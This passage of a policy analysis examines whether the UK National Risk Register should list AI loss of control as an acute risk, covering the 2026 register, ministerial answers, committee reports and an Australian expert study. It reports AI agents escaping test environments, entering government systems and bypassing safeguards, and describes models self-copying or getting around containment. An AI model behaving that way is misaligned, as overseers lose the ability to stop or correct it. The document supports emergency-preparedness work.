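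The Covid-19 Inquiry recommended an independent statutory body to assess how well prepared the whole UK was. The government agreed that it needed more outside scrutiny but refused to create the body, saying it had to remain responsible for its own plans and could not "outsource this role". This objection is weak because a body can assess plans without taking over responsibility for carrying them out. The National Audit Office, for example, examines departments' spending without running the departments.

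The government instead offered a series of expert panels, each with a chair from outside government, to review documents and interview officials. The UK Resilience Academy, a government training body, would convene them, and they would send their recommendations to the Cabinet Office and the lead department. According to the Cabinet Office, a pilot took place in December 2025, but the full programme had not started by July 2026. Eight separate, standing panels challenge the NSRA itself. Both sets of panels bring in outside expertise, but they depend on the Cabinet Office to choose what they examine and to act on what they find.

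Progress on vulnerability is harder to judge because the word has two meanings. Hilton and the Lords committee used it to mean how well the country could cope with a given disaster. The government promised in 2022 to consider this, but its later work has mostly been about vulnerable people, the people an emergency would hit hardest. Officials have written guidance on helping them and built a Risk Vulnerability Tool that finds areas where many people would need extra help. This work is useful for planning an evacuation, for example, but it doesn't show whether the government has a workable plan for the disaster as a whole.

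The National Capabilities Assessment is closer to what the reformers wanted, but it is an internal exercise, separate from the NSRA's scores. After the 2023 register came out, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience still argued that officials should assess vulnerability to acute risks as well as chronic ones.

### What became of the "Future Proof" proposals

| Proposal | What the government had done by the end of 2025 | Result |
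|---|---|---|
| A longer time horizon | Five years for non-malicious risks, two for malicious ones | Partly adopted |
| More attention to low-probability risks | Longer horizon separates rare hazards slightly better, but scenarios still leave out highly unlikely variations | Partly adopted at most; any minimum probability is classified |
| Assessment of vulnerability | New work on vulnerable people, and separate internal checks of response capabilities | Partly adopted |
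| Chief Risk Officer | Head of Resilience, with a mainly advisory role | Not adopted |
| Independent institute | Expert panels that advise the government | Not adopted |

The government made some of the changes the reformers had asked for, but it is not clear that they were the reason. The UK Government credits the Academy and the Lords committee with informing the changes to the NSRA. The Academy had recommended separating out chronic risks, which was probably the most important change for AI. Hilton may have had some influence through the committee, which took his evidence and agreed with him about unlikely disasters. But the Cabinet Office said it had separately identified many of the improvements the committee proposed, through its own reviews and those of other bodies.

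## AI loss of control and the risk register in 2026

In February 2026 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked the government whether the next National Risk Register would include AI loss-of-control scenarios, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. In these scenarios, AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop or correct them.

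Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied on 25 February without saying yes or no. In his answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, he said that the government kept every risk in the register under review so that it had the most appropriate scenarios for emergency planning. He added that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the Chronic Risks Analysis covered it. He also said that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had its own AI Risk Register, which did include loss-of-control scenarios.

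Little else about the AI Risk Register is public. Jarvis said it covered every kind of AI risk that could affect the UK, including risks to national security, defence, the economy and society. He did not say how DSIT scores the scenarios, whether outside experts review them or whether anyone has to plan for them. His answer does show that officials have already written loss-of-control scenarios of some kind.

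### The July 2026 register

The government published the next register on 14 July 2026. Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) gives the number of new risks as seven. Together with the official guide, it identifies them as:

- interference in the democratic process
- a cyber attack on data infrastructure
- other disruption to data infrastructure
- a cyber attack on water infrastructure
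- digital resilience failure, based on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024
- accidental damage to the national gas transmission network
- major disruption to the criminal justice system, which is probably the entry that the press release calls a cyber attack on police systems.

The government added seven risks and removed one, disruption to Russian gas supplies, so the total rose from 89 to 95. None of the additions is AI loss of control, and the 2025 register had no entry for it, so the 2026 register has none either. The classified NSRA might still include one.

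AI appears in the register mainly as something that makes other risks worse. The UK government gives the example of cyber attacks, which AI can automate, making them faster and letting less skilled people carry them out. Whenever officials update the assessment, the owner of each acute risk must show how chronic risks, including AI, could contribute to it or aggravate it. This duty partly makes up for how little the Chronic Risks Analysis requires of anyone. But it applies only to the owners of listed risks, so nobody has to consider an AI emergency that fits none of their scenarios.

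The new entries also show that officials will list a risk even when they are very uncertain about its likelihood and impact. *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that officials put each of the new cyber attacks at 5–25% likely, with up to 200 deaths. For digital resilience failure, their estimates range from 1% to over 25% likely and from moderate to catastrophic impact, covering three of the five bands on each scale.

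### The response to the AI agent incidents

During the summer, AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little human supervision, caused a series of security incidents. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, describes agents that broke out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, an announcement by the US Institute for Security and Technology (IST), the researcher Mariami Tkeshelashvili said the recent cybersecurity incidents involved "loss of control of frontier models". Under the 2019 rules, officials could reject a risk because there was too little evidence to assess it. That reason is weaker for AI loss of control now that smaller incidents of the same kind have happened.

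On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The government would also look at how to identify and report near misses, and explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks, including loss of control. It planned to use AI to check more government systems for weaknesses, after two pilots had helped to find and fix over a thousand.

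Most of this was preparatory work, and the government still had to settle the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators of essential services. But the announcement is hard to reconcile with treating AI only as a chronic risk. The Cabinet Office warned that a serious incident with AI agents could unfold faster and spread further than the emergencies governments are set up to handle. Such an incident would clearly count as an acute risk.

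None of the October measures added an entry to the register. The web page for the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) shows no revision since 14 July. Officials may have changed the classified NSRA since then without announcing it.

### The arguments over an acute entry

CLTR has kept working on AI emergencies since "Future Proof". In September 2025 it published a report on AI security incidents, which Gevao summarises in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. CLTR wanted the government to get information from AI companies about threats, use it to assess risks and plan for scenarios, and regularly test the country's readiness with those companies. It also wanted an AI bill that would require companies to report serious incidents and let the government direct them, or restrict access to their models, during a crisis. Longterm Wiki's *AI*, which has a copy of CLTR's page on the subject,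 lists two further projects from February 2026: a report on how the government can manage the risk of loss of control, and a prototype "observatory" to detect real incidents.

Researchers at the US research organisation RAND also treat loss of control as a problem for emergency planners. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends better security for the files that make up an AI model and stronger safety cultures among developers and governments. The paper supports the case for an acute entry, although much of it is about laws and company practices.

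An entry on AI loss of control in the risk register would make one department responsible for writing a scenario, having experts check it and planning for it. It would also make a national exercise easier to justify. The Cabinet Office says the largest home defence exercise in decades, due in 2027, will test the UK's response to hybrid attacks. An AI entry could lead to a similar exercise for a runaway AI system.

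Choosing a lead department would be useful in itself, because responsibility for AI is spread across several departments and agencies. In February the AI Risk Register belonged to DSIT. The October measures came from the Cabinet Office, the AI Security Institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), spoke the same day for the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). He said the Prime Minister had given him a seat at the cabinet table, which should help with coordination but doesn't settle which department would lead in an emergency.

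Listing the risk would not guarantee a good plan, as the missing SARS plan shows, and it would not give the lead department any power over AI companies. CLTR argued in 2025 that the government lacked the powers to intervene in a crisis, and in November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was still calling for powers to restrict or halt the use of a model. Without such powers, the department's plan could depend on a company agreeing to shut down its own system.

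One argument against an entry is that loss of control is hard to turn into a scenario. The term could cover an agent that deletes a company's files or a system that nobody can ever switch off. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, separates the possibilities by severity in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025):

- "Deviation" causes some harm, but too little to meet the economic threshold that the US government uses for national-level events.
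- "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain.
- "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be.

Bounded loss of control would suit the UK method best because it is serious enough to need central government and responders could still act on it. Officials would probably exclude strict loss of control as a highly unlikely variation, so an acute entry might leave out the existential catastrophe that "Future Proof" warned about. A way to shut AI systems down quickly could help with both kinds of loss of control.

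DSIT has already written some scenarios, so the difficulty of writing one is not a strong objection. A better objection is that AI mostly does harm through risks already on the register, which is how the government's guide presents it. Plenty of evidence supports this view. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in November that AI had assisted a cyber attack on the work and pensions ministry. The National Cyber Security Centre has warned the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years. Existing cyber entries could cover both, and the method discourages separate entries for risks with very similar consequences.

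However, two emergencies can have the same consequences but need different responses. A runaway AI system and a hostile state could cause the same power cut. But threatening to retaliate would be useless against the AI system, and stopping it might depend on the developer and on whichever data centres were running copies of it. Relying on a conventional cyber scenario to cover loss of control could repeat the mistake of using flu to represent every pandemic.

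Jarvis's answer also suggests that an entry is unnecessary because the AI Risk Register already covers loss of control. That register might be enough for a small group of specialists in central government, but it is internal, so it can't help local resilience forums, businesses or charities unless officials share its contents.

### An Australian test of the UK method

A 2025 study in Australia tried to score AI risks using the UK's approach. *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), the researchers' article in The Strategist, describes how 64 experts in AI and governance assessed five threats. Two involved AI agents, which might be unreliable or exceed their authority. The others were misuse of open-weight models, which people can modify to remove safety measures; easier access to dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to build biological weapons; and an AI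 lab's loss of control of a model. A lab might lose control because the model copied itself, improved itself repeatedly or got around its containment measures.

The experts estimated how likely each threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm in the next five years, and how severe that harm would be. They gave loss of control a 10–20% chance. Their top priority was access to dangerous capabilities, which they gave a 40–50% chance, with estimated harm of 201–1,000 deaths or $2–20 billion of damage a year in Australia. Between 78% and 93% of the experts rated current government measures as inadequate.

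The researchers concluded that loss of control was comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence. Their likelihood estimate falls within the UK's 5–25% band, as does the pandemic scenario's, but the two figures measure different things.

| | Australian study | UK assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What the likelihood covers | Any harm from the threat above a minimum | One written worst-case scenario |
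| Minimum harm | More than nine deaths or $20 million | Set by the scenario |
| Period | Five years for every threat | Five years for accidents, two for attacks |
| Who makes the estimate | A group of experts | The lead department, which experts then challenge |

The 10–20% likelihood covers any loss of control from about the second-lowest UK impact band upward, including one that kills ten people. The UK's pandemic figure, by contrast, is for a disease that makes up to half the population ill. A loss of control on that scale must be less likely than 10–20%, perhaps much less likely.

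Even so, it could easily be likely enough to list. If only one in a hundred of the harmful incidents were as bad as a pandemic, the chance of one that bad over five years would be 0.1–0.2%. That is in the UK's lowest likelihood band, the same band as a civil nuclear accident. Per year, it is still at least 20 times the 1 in 100,000 minimum in the 2019 rules.

The five-year period also makes deliberate attacks look more likely than they would in a UK assessment. If the risk is steady, a 40–50% chance over five years is about 18–24% over two. This would move access to dangerous capabilities from the UK's top likelihood band to the one below.

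All of these figures are guesses about events with little precedent, and people who work on AI may rate its dangers higher than other experts would. But the concern isn't limited to AI specialists. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on a US survey in which dozens of serving and former officials put the risk of losing control of AI at 10% or more. Nearly half of the survey's respondents had worked in the Defense Department. The officials who gave that estimate may not have been a majority, though, and a general chance of losing control is even less comparable to a UK score than the Australian figure is.

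The study shows that experts can put numbers on loss of control, but UK officials could not copy those numbers directly onto their grid. They would first have to choose a scenario and estimate its likelihood. The Australian researchers have made their threat definitions and stress-test scenarios available to regulators and security agencies, and officials could use these as a starting point.

### Warnings in November

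On 16 November the House of Lords National Resilience Committee published *Are we ready?*, the report of its inquiry into emergency planning. Members called the government complacent and most of its resilience plans out of date. They said existing plans dealt with one emergency at a time, such as a power cut or a cyber attack, when several could happen at once or set each other off. This criticism could apply to AI, because copies of the same system may be running in many organisations when something goes wrong.

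The committee wanted more planning and prevention, and a legal duty on companies and public services to run regular stress tests. It also called for a Cabinet minister solely responsible for resilience, with a Chief Resilience Officer at the highest civil service grade. The Chief Resilience Officer would be closer to the Chief Risk Officer in "Future Proof" than the current Head of Resilience is.

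In *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026), the House of Lords National Resilience Committee cited the director of MI5, who had said that AI was "supercharging" risks ranging from cyber attacks to biological weapons. The register likewise treats AI as something that makes other threats worse. The committee's key recommendations do not include an AI entry or a new way to score risks. The committee did find that the government had not communicated national risks openly or consistently enough, a complaint that fits the unpublished AI Risk Register.

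Two days later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in how the UK governs AI. The first was that nobody had defined which harms were acceptable or set risk thresholds. Most of the others were about AI companies, which have no legal duty to give the government access to their models, have their safety claims independently checked or report incidents. New rules on these points would also help with national risk assessment. To estimate the chance of a serious loss of control, officials need to know how often smaller ones happen, and at present they depend on companies to volunteer that information.

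In a letter that Burnham quoted to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, the AI Security Institute said it was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. That makes emergency planning more important, since the government cannot assume that developers will prevent every serious incident. The Straits Times reported that Burnham's main proposal was a G20 agreement on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027, though he accepted that the world could not wait until the leaders' summit that November to act.
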